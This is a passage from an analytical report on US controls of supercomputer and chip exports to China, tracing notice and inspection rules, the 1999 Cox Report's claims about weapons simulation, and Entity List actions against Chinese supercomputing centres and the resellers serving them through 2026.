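2. Commerce passes the notice within 24 hours to the Defense, Energy and State Departments and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.
3. Each agency, including Commerce, has ten days to object in writing.
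4. If any of them objects, the exporter must apply for a licence. If none does, the sale may go ahead.

The act also required Commerce to set up a procedure for exporters to ask about questionable buyers. The president could raise the 2,000 MTOPS threshold, but only 180 days after justifying the change to Congress. He could remove countries from the list after 120 days, but not China, Russia, India, Israel or Pakistan.

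Berger warned that the notices would strain the agencies and "could create a bureaucratic logjam", but Reinsch's own figures did not support this. He had testified that companies were exporting only about two such computers a week. GAO's data for fiscal year 1997 show 171 computers going to Tier 3, or just over three a week, and five agencies could surely handle that many. The industry's complaint looks stronger over a longer period, because Tier 3 sales had nearly tripled in a year and commercial computers were getting faster, while the threshold could change only slowly. Reinsch predicted that the "absurdity" of the provision would soon become obvious.

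A notice would probably have stopped the Silicon Graphics sale, because an Energy Department official would have recognised the institute's name. It is less clear that one would have stopped the IBM sale, because the subsidiary used a Russian intermediary and was willing to break the law. If the 10,000 MTOPS that Arms Control Today gives for the 16 IBM computers was their combined rating, they averaged about 625 each and would not have needed a notice. The rule on weapons work already required a licence for these computers, and the subsidiary ignored it.

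The system still relied on exporters to file the notices. The bureau said that Silicon Graphics had filed none for shipments to China and the United Arab Emirates in October 1998 and to Qatar in February 2000, which were among the violations the company settled in 2003.

### What a visit can show

The act's most demanding provision required post-shipment verification, a visit after delivery to check that a computer is where the exporter said it would be. Commerce had to verify every computer above 2,000 MTOPS shipped to a Tier 3 country after the act became law, and explain to Congress each year why it had missed any. Reinsch said the duty would last "in perpetuity" and create a serious resource problem. In the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened*, he objects that it would waste scarce inspection staff.

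Earlier inspections had been few. In the three years before GAO's report, embassy officials had checked 20 computers, and special teams from Washington had made 19 visits in 1997. China allowed no checks, while Britain, Germany and France did not let American officials inspect but carried out the checks themselves and passed on the results.

Inspectors visiting a site could confirm that a computer had not been moved, but they could not normally tell what it had been used for. The same computer could run a weather model during an inspection and a weapons simulation that night, with no visible difference. Energy Department laboratory officials told GAO that users could easily conceal their work and that the inspectors had no special training in computers. Specialists could examine a computer's internal data, but this would be costly and intrusive.

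Confirming a computer's location did not even show who was using it. The Chinese Academy of Sciences advertised its Silicon Graphics supercomputer as available to all the major scientific and technological institutes across China. An inspector could find the machine where the exporter had said it would be while a user in another city ran a program on it over the network.

For some licensed exports, the government had imposed conditions that dealt more directly with how the computer was used. It could require the exporter or the buyer to restrict access, keep logs of the programs that ran, accept inspections at short notice or allow remote electronic monitoring. Commerce officials told GAO that they no longer reviewed logs, had never made a short-notice visit and did no remote monitoring. They regarded the exporter as responsible for carrying out these checks on its own customer.

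In January 1998 the Commerce Department drafted rules that would have let buyers report on their own use of the machines, with no apparent penalty if they failed to. Computer companies called the rules unenforceable because they would bind foreign firms. Milhollin said the department was treating supercomputers "like blenders and fishing rods", whose owners fill in a card and mail it.

In June 1998, China agreed to terms for visits to check the end use of American high-technology exports in general, but the agreement did not give inspectors free access. The Clinton administration said it could not get any country to accept visits without notice. Buyers would therefore have time to prepare. Critics called the checks that followed erratic and incomplete, and in October 1999 Congress told the president to seek a more "open and transparent system" from China.

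Congress also conceded part of the industry's case that month by letting the inspection threshold rise with the notice threshold. Commerce had argued that it was wasteful to visit every site regardless of the customer's business or how often inspectors had already been there. This was the better of the industry's two complaints about cost, because a visit used up an inspector's time and revealed little about how a computer was used, while a notice took an official little time and could stop a sale.

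In January 2002 Michael Garcia, the Commerce official in charge of export enforcement, testified that the backlog had reached about 700 inspections. Some of the computers in the backlog were no longer fast enough to fall under the controls. Garcia also said that Chinese authorities had denied inspectors access to advanced computers with potential military uses.

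## The Cox Report on Chinese weapons computing

Inspectors could not find out what Chinese buyers did with American computers, so a House committee tried to work it out from other evidence. The House set up the select committee on 18 June 1998 to investigate transfers of American technology to China, after newspapers reported that two American satellite makers, Loral and Hughes, had helped China improve its rockets. Christopher Cox, a Republican, chaired the committee, which had five Republicans and four Democrats. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*, the committee turned to nuclear espionage only after Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, raised the subject in October 1998, and it took testimony about it on just two days.

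The members approved the report unanimously on 30 December 1998 and issued it in classified form on 3 January 1999. They then negotiated with the Clinton administration over what to declassify, and published a three-volume version on 25 May.

The House Select Committee's chapter on computers relied on the Commerce Department's export records, GAO's September 1998 report on the decision to loosen the controls, the two Stanford studies, an Energy Department intelligence note, briefings from the weapons laboratories and interviews with computer scientists. Nearly all of this concerned American computers, weapons and rules. For Chinese military computing, the committee cited mostly press articles, Chinese strategists' published writings and market reports. The classified version may contain better evidence.

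### What the committee counted

The committee's firmest evidence was its count of American computers above 2,000 MTOPS.

| What the committee counted | Period | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Exports without a licence | 1996 | 23 |
| Exports without a licence | 1997 | 123 |
| Notices of planned exports | January–September 1998 | 434 |
| Approved licences | 1994–1998 | 23 |
| Total | | 603 |

The committee concluded that China "may have received" 603 American high-performance computers since 1996. The total is an upper estimate, because a company that files a notice or gets a licence does not always ship the machine. Three of the 434 notices were for Hong Kong, and some of the licences may date from before 1996. The committee also reported that about 77 per cent of the exported machines were below 4,000 MTOPS. That share comes from a tally of the past year's reported exports, not from the 603.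 (The committee gives a figure of 388 machines, while 77 per cent of 603 would be 464.)

These faults do not change the main finding that sales grew very quickly. GAO had counted 77 unlicensed exports to China between January 1996 and September 1997. If both counts are right, another 69 computers went to China in the last three months of 1997.

According to the committee's figures, the licensed computers cost about $1.2 million each on average, while those in the 1998 notices cost about $223,000. Fairly ordinary servers had evidently reached the 2,000 MTOPS threshold by 1998, so part of the growth came from more of the market meeting the definition.

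The committee also described several illegal exports. Its account of the Sun Microsystems computer in Changsha helps to explain why other sources differ on the buyer. Sun's Hong Kong dealer sold the machine in December 1996 to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but someone resold it to the Changsha institute before delivery. China's trade ministry first told the American embassy that the Changsha institute had no military ties. It later said that the institute did not exist and the real buyer was the Yuanwang Corporation, which reportedly belonged to the commission in charge of China's defence industry.

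In another case, a Texas company called New World Transtechnology pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computers to a Chinese nuclear equipment factory in 1992. The court fined it $10,000. This is the closest the public chapter comes to documenting a Chinese nuclear customer, but the committee did not say whether the factory worked on weapons.

### What the committee judged

The committee judged that China "has been using high performance computers for nuclear weapons applications", but did not say that the computers were American. It also predicted that China was "almost certain to use" American computers for this work. The public chapter documents no case of an American computer running a Chinese weapons program.

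The committee admitted that it had little information on how China used such machines, and that specific military uses were hard to determine. It reasoned mainly from China's need for the computers and its opportunity to use them for weapons. The Energy Department had advised that if China obeyed the test ban, it would need fast computers for its nuclear weapons more than any other country would. China could buy them, and nobody could check what it did with them. The committee called the inspection terms China had accepted wholly inadequate.

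This inference is reasonable and probably right. China wanted smaller warheads, so its designers probably used the best computers they could get. But the inference doesn't establish how many American machines reached them or how much better those machines were than the ones they already had, and both are needed to estimate the harm from exports.

According to *Technology Transfer to China* (Smith, McLoughlin and Boesman, 1999), the committee found that Chinese users had circumvented American export policy and that American officials had not properly monitored or enforced it. The finding about American officials is well supported, but the evidence for circumvention is a handful of cases, most involving exports from the early 1990s.

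### Could computing and stolen designs replace tests?

The committee's most serious argument linked espionage to computer exports. It said that China had stolen American warhead designs but could no longer test weapons based on them, because it had signed the test ban in 1996. American computers, it argued, might let China simulate those tests instead. The committee thought that machines of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS might be powerful enough to help China use two of the stolen designs without further tests, the W-70, a neutron bomb, and the W-88, the warhead on the Trident submarine missile.

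The evidence that China had some American design information was good. In 1995 the CIA obtained a secret Chinese document with design information on the W-88 from an informant. The committee said Chinese intelligence had directed the informant. In their April 1999 damage assessment, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the intelligence agencies agreed that China had at least basic design information on several modern American weapons, but they could not tell whether it had blueprints. They thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own programme than to copy American warheads. A simulation needs exact shapes and materials, so without blueprints Chinese designers would have had to work out a lot themselves.

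The claim about computer speed is harder to defend. The committee itself said that machines of this class suited modest changes to a warhead China had already tested, while a new warhead would need about a million MTOPS. The argument therefore holds only if China had already tested something close to the stolen designs.

China may have already done the most important work on its new warheads through nuclear testing. It tested smaller warheads between 1992 and 1996, and John Spratt, a Democrat on the committee, said that it had tested a neutron bomb and a derivative of the W-88, though it had replicated neither American weapon. If so, computers would still help China adapt and maintain the tested warheads, but this is a smaller benefit than being able to design a new warhead without tests.

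American simulation programs and test data would reduce the computing power China needed. The committee judged that if China stole them and ran them on imported American computers, it "could diminish its need for further nuclear testing". The theft was mostly hypothetical when the committee wrote this. The committee named three programs that China had acquired, but *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), a critique from Stanford University, identified them as reactor engineering programs available worldwide. In March 1999 the FBI discovered that a Los Alamos scientist had copied secret weapons programs to an unclassified computer. The Stanford critics knew of no evidence that a foreign country had received the copied programs.

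Even with the programs, a government would have to trust a warhead it had never exploded. In his nuclear chapter of the Stanford critique, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky cited Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, who thought no responsible designer would stockpile a weapon designed with foreign programs. Agnew said such programs are incomplete and might contain deliberate faults. They also contain values that American scientists fitted to particular weapons, so they could mislead a designer working on a different one.

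Panofsky also pointed out that the designers of the W-88 had used computers much slower than those on the open market in 1999. This objection is weaker because those designers could test their work.

Panofsky thought the best protection against China's use of stolen designs was for the test ban to enter into force. The committee's own figures support him. If China needed a million MTOPS to develop a new warhead without tests, and could legally buy an American machine with only about a hundredth of that, a ban on testing would restrict it far more than a limit of 2,000 or 7,000 MTOPS. Linking computers could narrow the gap but would not supply the missing test data.

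### Chinese users at American laboratories

Chinese scientists could use American computers without importing them if an American laboratory gave them access. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it and may require a licence. The committee thought the rule generally covered foreign nationals who used the weapons laboratories' fast computers, whether in person or over the internet.

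Commerce Department officials could not remember the weapons laboratories ever applying for a deemed export licence. The laboratories did not rate their computers in MTOPS, and many had trouble converting their own units. The committee found that foreign nationals were using one national laboratory computer, modest by the Energy Department's standards, that was rated well above the export threshold, and that nobody had applied for a licence. The committee said that without a proper audit of the programs visitors ran, the laboratories could not show that Chinese users were not doing weapons work.

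The committee was also worried about universities. Five took part in the simulation programme that supports the American nuclear stockpile, and hundreds of their students and staff had access to computers that the weapons laboratories used. Up to half were foreign nationals. The committee's heading referred to Chinese students with "U.S. citizen-like access", but the public chapter does not give the number of Chinese nationals among them. The phrase properly applies to Chinese permanent residents, whom the export rules treated as Americans.

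These findings show careless administration, but not that any Chinese visitor ran weapons code. The rule may also not have applied as widely as the committee believed. A visitor who runs his own program on a fast computer gets its results, but does not necessarily learn how to build the computer or see any controlled source code.

In November 1998 the energy secretary ordered a task force to review foreigners' use of the laboratories' computers and report within six months. Panofsky, in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, objected that the committee alleged extensive losses from scientific contacts without weighing them against the benefits. The Stanford critics thought one benefit was that contacts helped the laboratories recruit good scientists, who would avoid an institution cut off from colleagues elsewhere.

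### China's own computers

The committee dismissed China's ability to make its own supercomputers, writing that "there really is no domestic HPC industry." IBM, Silicon Graphics and the Japanese company NEC dominated the Chinese market for parallel computers. In 1997 China had unveiled its own machine, the Galaxy III, rated at 10,000 MTOPS, but it used Western processors. The committee thought that China could not mass-produce such machines at a reasonable cost, and that its software for them lagged further behind than its hardware.

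This was a fair description of the market, and it supported the case for export controls, since a country that cannot make a product has to buy it. But a weapons laboratory needs only one or two machines, not mass production, and the Galaxy III was already about as fast as the best American computers that China had legally bought.

The committee's technical appendix weakens the case further. Officials at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had said that a country could reach about 50,000 MTOPS by linking commercial machines, limited only by how much it could spend. One supplier of the necessary networks already had a customer in China. China also bought millions of personal computers a year, and Chinese companies assembled about 60 per cent of them, mostly with American processors. The committee acknowledged this but also repeated specialists' view that many important security problems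 would run badly on linked machines.

### Recommendations and replies

The committee made 38 recommendations, of which four were specifically about computers. In the House Select Committee's *Recommendations of the Select Committee* (1999), it supported selling computers to China for commercial but not military purposes, and asked Congress for laws that would require:

- a review by the Energy Department, with practical tests of how well linked computers could do national security work;
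- an annual assessment by the intelligence agencies of the threat from computer exports to China;
- an open inspection system in China by 30 September 1999, with visits by Americans without notice;
- efforts to persuade other computer-making countries to adopt similar policies.

If China did not accept the inspection system in time, the committee wanted the government to lower the maximum speed of computers that China could buy, refuse licences or take other appropriate measures. Otherwise it did not ask for a lower threshold. Two of its four proposals were for research into what linked computers could do and how much exports to China mattered, and its argument depended on both questions.

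The Clinton administration accepted the substance of nearly all the recommendations but not all of the analysis. The White House's *Response to the Report of the Select Committee* (1999) addressed computers in two sentences. The administration agreed that America should sell China computers for commercial use only, and stated that it had not licensed any high-performance computers for military purposes. The statement about licensing was a poor answer to the committee, because 580 of the 603 computers the committee had counted had not needed a licence. The administration was more direct about other suppliers, saying that it did not believe they would accept a binding arrangement against China like the old CoCom and that it was not seeking one.

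Computer makers replied that the definition was out of date. An industry spokesman named Hoydysh said in Washington Technology's *Cox Report Stokes Export Control Debate* (1999) that foreign companies had sold 20,000 computers of one low-end class in China in 1997. None had exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, but he predicted that machines of that class would do so by 2000 and that foreign companies would then be selling 60,000 of them. Foreign competition at that speed was still a forecast, but a reasonable one given how quickly computers were getting faster.

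The committee recognized that American companies wanted thresholds high enough to keep personal computers and workstations free of controls. They wanted this because, by the committee's estimate, they could hope for about $1.8 billion a year from these machines in China, far more than they earned there from high-performance computers.

The academic critics said much less about computers than about espionage. The Stanford assessment has no chapter on computers and refers readers to an earlier Stanford study of computer exports. It mainly criticizes the way the committee argued. The committee made broad accusations with little support, rarely compared China's conduct with that of other states, and did not separate what China had stolen from what it had learned from publications or worked out for itself. It also made some elementary mistakes, such as writing that the United States had never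 deployed a neutron bomb, when it had deployed three kinds. Physics Today (American Institute of Physics, 1999) also described the report as tending to exaggerate China's nuclear capability.

Spratt had voted for the report, but on the day of its release he said it contained statements that "will not bear scrutiny". He explained that the committee had relied on a few witnesses on nuclear espionage and had not checked their testimony with experts at the laboratories. Panofsky reported that Democratic leaders in Congress had decided not to turn the report into a partisan dispute, so the unanimous vote is a poorer guide to the strength of the evidence than it appears.

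### Higher thresholds

The main law on computer exports to China was already in force when the committee began work. President Clinton signed it, including its requirement for ten days' notice, in November 1997, seven months before the House created the committee. McLoughlin and Fergusson nevertheless present the notice requirement as partly a response to the committee. That law required the 434 notices the committee counted.

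In July 1999, within ten weeks of the report's publication, the administration raised the civilian limit for China and the rest of Tier 3 from 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS. The new limit was about the speed of the two fastest American computers that China had bought. In November, GAO found that the administration's justification did not fully address what the law required. The committee's deadline for open inspections had passed by then, but the administration did not lower the limit as the committee had proposed.

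Exports kept growing. GAO counted 1,924 high-performance computers that the government had approved for China between November 1997 and August 1999, more than three times the committee's total for a longer period. Of the 4,092 approved for all sensitive countries, only 141, or 3.4 per cent, required a licence, which indicated a possible link to armed forces or weapons programmes. This low figure is only partly reassuring, because a Pentagon study quoted by the committee had found that officials assumed a buyer was legitimate when they had no information about it.

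At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in late 1999, the opening speaker said GAO had concluded that the notices had helped keep American supercomputers from potentially dangerous buyers. The hearing was part of a review of the administration's plan to let faster computers go to Tier 3 countries without notice. Congress had until 23 January 2000 to consider the plan.

Members of Congress continued to cite the report. At a hearing of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, its chairman, Fred Thompson, used it to argue that powerful computers had dangerous military uses as well as civilian ones. Officials were already preparing to raise the export limit again. *Group Pushes New Computer Export Policy* (National Journal's Technology Daily, 2000) reported that an interagency group had sent its recommendations to the White House in December 1999. By August 2000 the limit for China was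 28,000 MTOPS, more than twice the rating of any computer in the committee's count.

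## Naming the buyer: the 2015 listing of Chinese supercomputing centres

In early 2015 the world's fastest computer, Tianhe-2 in Guangzhou, ran on American processors, 80,000 of them according to Fox Business' *The U.S. Government Crushes Intel Corporation's Chinese Supercomputer Chip Sales*. American limits on computer speed had not prevented this because they applied mainly to complete machines, and China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) had bought the processors and built the computer itself. To cut off the supply, the US government used a control based on who the buyer is, regardless of what the product can do.

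### How a listing works

The Entity List is a public list of foreign organisations and people to which exports need a licence. The Commerce Department created it on 3 February 1997 to deal with nuclear proliferation, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025). The grounds for listing have since widened to cover any activity contrary to American national security or foreign policy.

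A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides who goes on the Entity List. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), a majority can add a name, but removing or changing an entry requires a unanimous vote.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the buyer has acted against American interests, is doing so, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The 2015 rule's paragraph on the Chinese supercomputing centres uses "articulated" instead, probably by mistake, which would mean that somebody had already stated the facts. Under either wording, the committee must have facts that it could state, but the bureau does not have to publish them. This partly addresses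 Reinsch's 1997 objection that naming a buyer could expose intelligence sources.

The licence requirement for buyers listed in 2015 covered every item subject to the Export Administration Regulations, however ordinary. It applied to exports from the United States, re-exports from other countries and sales between Chinese companies, whether the listed body was the purchaser, an intermediary or the final user. No licence exceptions were available. Each entry also has a review policy. Under "case-by-case review" officials consider each application on its merits, and under a "presumption of denial" they normally refuse.

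Unlike sales to ordinary buyers, sales to a listed buyer needed a licence whatever the computer's rating, even for a single server processor. Officials therefore did not have to keep raising a performance threshold as computers improved, and a buyer could not escape the control by linking ordinary machines, because those needed licences too. But the control depended entirely on the seller knowing who the buyer was.

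Names are an unreliable way to identify a buyer. The 2015 rule also removed a German entry, SATCO GmbH, which the committee had listed in 2013 as part of a procurement ring that violated American sanctions. The listing was hurting an unrelated company with the same name, and the listed SATCO, which had a Bremen address, was not a legally established company there.

The bureau publishes listings without warning. It explained in 2015 that a buyer with advance notice could rush its purchases or set up new aliases and addresses before the rule took effect.

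### The refusal to Intel

NUDT's earlier machine, Tianhe-1A, also contained American processors and was the fastest in the world in 2010. Tianhe-2 ran at 33.86 petaflops, or 33,860 trillion operations a second. Popular Science's *The Global Race To Build The Fastest Supercomputer* noted that this was nearly twice the speed of the best American computer. Intel had supplied Tianhe-2's main processors, called Xeon, and the Xeon Phi chips that accelerated its calculations. A commentator for TOP500, which ranks the world's fastest machines, wrote that Intel had given a discount of nearly 70 per cent and gained a major foothold in Asia in return.

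The Chinese government planned to enlarge Tianhe-2 in 2015 with more Intel chips. The sequence of events was:

- **August 2014:** The Commerce Department tells Intel that it needs a licence to ship Xeon and Xeon Phi parts for certain supercomputer projects of Inspur, a Chinese computer maker. Intel applies.
- **Late autumn 2014:** The government refuses the licence.
- **18 February 2015:** The bureau adds NUDT and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin to the Entity List.
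- **April 2015:** Intel confirms the refusal to The Register (2015).

The refusal came before the listing, so the listing did not block the upgrade, although news reports in April tended to conflate the two. The August notice resembles notices Commerce could already send exporters in the 1990s about suspected weapons uses. Such a notice binds only the company that receives it, whereas the listing bound every supplier. eWeek reported that it barred Nvidia as well as Intel from selling to the four institutions.

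Intel's spokesman, Chuck Mulloy, gave the date of the refusal in a Wall Street Journal report, which China Economic Review summarised in *US agencies block exports to Chinese supercomputer projects*. TechWarm quotes him as saying that Intel had been selling "standard off-the-shelf parts". He was right that any unlisted Chinese company could buy such processors, and this would have been a good defence if the controls had been based on a performance threshold.

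The blocked upgrade would have doubled Tianhe-2's speed, according to the TOP500 commentator. Fox Business reported a larger increase, from 33 petaflops to over 110, but it was comparing the machine's speed on a benchmark with the upgrade's theoretical peak. A computer twice as fast can run a three-dimensional simulation with cells about 16 per cent narrower in the same time.

Tianhe-2 was already more than 30,000 times as fast as the minimum the Cox committee had given in 1999 for full three-dimensional nuclear modelling. If Chinese weapons designers were using it, refusing Intel a licence limited how much their computing could grow but did not deny them anything the committee had thought essential.

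### What the government published as evidence

The bureau made its public case against the four institutions in two sentences of the rule. It stated that NUDT had used American processors and boards to produce the two Tianhe machines, and that the machines "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". That phrase comes from the part of the export regulations on nuclear end uses and covers much more than detonating a bomb. Fox Business summarised the restricted activities as the "design, development, or fabrication" of nuclear weapons.

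Nobody disputed the first statement, since Intel's part in Tianhe-2 was well known. The bureau gave no supporting facts for the second. It did not name the weapons designers using the machines, give dates, or distinguish between Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 or between the three centres. In 2019 it gave a slightly different reason, saying that the supercomputers were believed to support "nuclear explosive simulation and military simulation activities". This made clear that the issue was simulation, but it also widened the accusation to military work in general.

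The committee chose case-by-case review for the four Chinese institutions, a milder policy than the accusation would suggest. The same rule set a presumption of denial for seven people and businesses in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates, listed for supporting the Haqqani Network, a militant group. The committee gave no reason for the milder policy, but officials probably wanted to be able to approve some sales because the centres had many civilian users.

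The centres presented themselves as civilian facilities. According to teiss, the one in Tianjin opened in 2009 to carry out applied research and improve the quality of Chinese innovation. It has more than 6,000 clients across China, including defence agencies, according to Yee's CNN report, *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers*. The American claim is plausible because a weapons institute could be one of the thousands of clients sharing a centre, but this sharing also makes the claim hard for an outsider to check.

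CNN reported an apparent theft of data from the Tianjin centre. In February 2026 an account calling itself FlamingChina posted samples on Telegram and offered to sell the rest, which it said came to more than 10 petabytes. The samples appeared to include documents marked "secret" and renderings of bombs and missiles. UNITED24 Media reported that they also contained simulations of weapons effects. CNN could not verify where the data came from, though several experts thought it looked genuine. If the data is genuine, the centre has done military work, as the bureau maintained. But the published descriptions of the samples do not mention nuclear warhead design, and data that surfaced in 2026 is weak evidence of what the centre was doing in 2015.

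Some analysts doubted that nuclear weapons were the main reason for the American decision. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told Popular Science that China had recently become better at computing for military intelligence. He thought this was driving some of the American response, along with the need to rethink American signals intelligence after Edward Snowden's disclosures. Tim Stevens of King's College London said intelligence agencies want fast computers so they can find connections in enormous amounts of data and follow attacks on networks almost as they happen.

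This explanation fits the timing better. China had conducted no nuclear test since 1996, so its interest in simulation was not new, and Tianhe-1A had led the world for a time with American chips without prompting a listing. Two things count against the explanation. Much intelligence work is searching many separate records, which ordinary data centres do well, so cutting off four institutions would have done little to hinder it. And the committee did not need a nuclear pretext, because it listed the four under a section of the regulations that covers any activity contrary to national security. It could have cited military intelligence, or been vague, as it was in later listings. Most likely, officials did have some information about nuclear use, and the general growth of Chinese military computing made them act on it.

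In mid-2015 China announced its own export restrictions on supercomputing technology and high-performance drones. The announcement may have been a reply to the listing, but it also came a week after President Obama launched a programme to build a computer 30 times as powerful as Tianhe-2. China's more important response was to develop its own processors.

### From centres to chip designers

The US government used the same method three more times in the next six years.

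| Date | Added to the list | Stated ground | Review policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | NUDT and the centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin | Use of the Tianhe machines in nuclear explosive activities | Case by case |
| June 2019 | Sugon, Higon, two Haiguang chip companies and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute | Military customers or owners, and Sugon's stakes in the chip companies | Presumption of denial |
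| June 2020 | Ten bodies tied to the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP) | Buying American items for activities contrary to US interests | Presumption of denial |
| April 2021 | The centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, and three chip designers | Support for the armed forces, military modernisation "and/or" weapons of mass destruction | Presumption of denial |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) identified Sugon, the Wuxi institute and NUDT as the three organisations leading China's effort to build an exascale computer, which performs a billion billion operations a second. More of the evidence was public than in 2015. Sugon had acknowledged military users of its computers, and the Wuxi institute belonged to a research institute of the People's Liberation Army's General Staff. The case against Higon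 and the two Haiguang companies was based on ownership and risk. One of them designed server processors of the same general type as Intel's, so the United States was now also restricting companies whose chips might replace the American ones.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) extended this approach to the chip designers Phytium, Sunway Microelectronics and the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center. It gave the least public justification of the four, covering all seven organisations in a single sentence. The "and/or" in that sentence makes it unclear which of them, if any, the committee connected with nuclear weapons. By then, the consequences for the buyer were harsher than in 2015.

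### Aliases and affiliates

The 2019 rule also described how NUDT, since its listing in 2015, had bought items under the name Hunan Guofang Keji University, using four addresses that were not on the list. *Guofang keji* is Chinese for "national defence technology", and Hunan is the province where the university is located. All four addresses were in the same district of Changsha as the listed one. A supplier that knew some Chinese could easily have recognised the customer, but one that ran the name through screening software might have found no match. The committee added the alias and the addresses, and the revised entry put NUDT under a presumption of denial.

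Commerce had already added CAEP, which develops China's nuclear weapons, to the list on 30 June 1997, the year the list began. Yet until June 2020 the policy on sales to it was case-by-case review, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List, Revision of Certain Entries* (2020). This did not mean that officials approved the sales, but it was an odd policy for a nuclear weapons laboratory when a tyre dealer could face a presumption of denial. The rule that an entry can change only by unanimous vote may help to explain why the policy lasted 23 years.

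The ten bodies that the committee added in 2020 were owned by, run by or directly affiliated with CAEP. They included research centres for computational science and high-pressure physics and, judging by their names, at least three trading companies. Another of the ten, Beijing Jincheng Huanyu Electronics, had an address at 64 Mianshan Road in Mianyang, which the committee added to CAEP's own entry the same day. Before then, a supplier who checked that address against CAEP's entry would have found no match.

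### How CAEP went on buying

The tighter policy did not stop CAEP's purchases. Lin and Strumpf (2023) reviewed procurement documents for the Wall Street Journal article *China's Top Nuclear-Weapons Lab Used American Computer Chips Decades After Ban* and found that the academy had bought advanced American chips, including some made by Intel and Nvidia, at least a dozen times in two and a half years. On that timeline, the purchases began around the time the committee imposed its presumption of denial, or soon after. A licence review policy affects only sales for which someone applies for a licence.

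Data Center Dynamics, citing the Journal's findings, reported that CAEP got the chips from resellers in China. The Register's *China shops around US bans to power its nuclear weapons research program* (2023) added that CAEP had probably used shell companies too. In 2015, an analyst at the research company IHS had told Electronics360 that a shell company could easily buy Xeon processors and ship them to China. American rules require a licence even when one Chinese company sells the chips to another, but a reseller with no business in the United States risks little by breaking them.

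The Journal also found at least 34 research papers from CAEP over the previous decade that mentioned using American semiconductors. Nuclear experts identified at least seven of them as relevant to maintaining nuclear weapons. The papers are much better public evidence that American chips had helped Chinese weapons scientists than either the Cox committee or the 2015 rule provided. But they concern CAEP's own work and do not confirm the claim about the three Tianhe centres.

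According to SAN, many of the chips went to a CAEP laboratory for computational fluid dynamics, the simulation of how gases and liquids flow. Such simulations can model nuclear explosions, but they have many other uses, so the purchases alone do not show what the laboratory was calculating.

A dozen purchases through resellers would also be hard to scale up to the 80,000 processors in Tianhe-2. A listing is most effective against a very large order for a famous machine, which the manufacturer has to supply directly and will certainly recognise, and least effective against small orders of common parts. *Despite Export Ban, Top Chinese Nuke Lab Uses US Chips* (Quinn 2023) quotes a former trade official who called restrictions on overseas sales "insanely difficult to enforce". That is a fair description for small orders, which may be all a weapons laboratory needs to study modest changes to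 tested warheads.

### Resellers and rented machines in 2026

Listed buyers were still using the same route in 2026. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) describes a June contract worth about $22,000 for "one batch" of Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics cards and DGX Spark desktop computers. The buyer was the Jinan centre, on the list since 2021, and the supplier was a company in Tianjin. The notice did not give quantities or specify whether the cards were the standard version, which no Chinese customer may import without a licence, or one made for the Chinese market. The difference hardly matters for Jinan, because a listed centre needs a licence even for the DGX Spark, which Nvidia openly sells in China.

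For the Reuters article *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, Baptista (2026) examined 26 procurement and corporate records from that year. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xian, which does research on missiles and military aircraft, has been on the list since 2001. In October it bought two H200 processors, among Nvidia's most capable, from a local supplier for about $123,000. The buyer was the university's management school, which does not suggest weapons work.

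The university's rental contracts are more worrying. Baptista found five in which it paid Chinese companies for time on servers with restricted Nvidia chips. Another of its institutes bought computing services that required at least 24 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, for simulations of structures and fluid flow. The chips stay with the supplier in such a deal, so exporters and customs officers see no delivery to a listed buyer. American export rules of January 2026 require safeguards against remote use by listed bodies, but only for chips exported under those rules. The records contained little information about where the rented servers were or how their owners had acquired the chips.

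### Owners and middlemen

In September 2025 the bureau tried to close one of the gaps with its Affiliates Rule. Until then, a listing covered the listed body's branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries. A listed organisation could set up a new company, buy through it, and set up another once the committee had listed the first. The bureau said it had spent substantial effort publishing successive rules to name such companies. Under the new rule, any company at least half owned by one or more listed bodies automatically fell under the same restrictions. Sellers had to find out who owned their customers and were liable even for honest mistakes.

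The rule was in force for six weeks before the government suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the two countries. A company wholly owned by a listed Chinese laboratory can therefore still buy American goods as an unlisted customer, unless the bureau has named it separately or the seller knows the goods are going to the laboratory.

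Even if it had been in force, the Affiliates Rule would have addressed only part of the evasion. It would have covered those of CAEP's ten affiliates that the academy owned, but not necessarily those it ran without owning. The rule was based on ownership, so it was irrelevant to NUDT's alias, which was another name for a body already on the list. It would not have covered an independent reseller in Xian or Tianjin.

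The committee can list such intermediaries by name. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to list Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six other businesses in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that the stated ground was a significant risk that they would divert advanced computing products to unauthorised users. Megaspeed had earlier denied wrongdoing. Listing a large intermediary can interrupt supply for a time, but a new company can take over the business, and the committee then has to find it and gather enough facts to list it too.

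## What denied countries built instead

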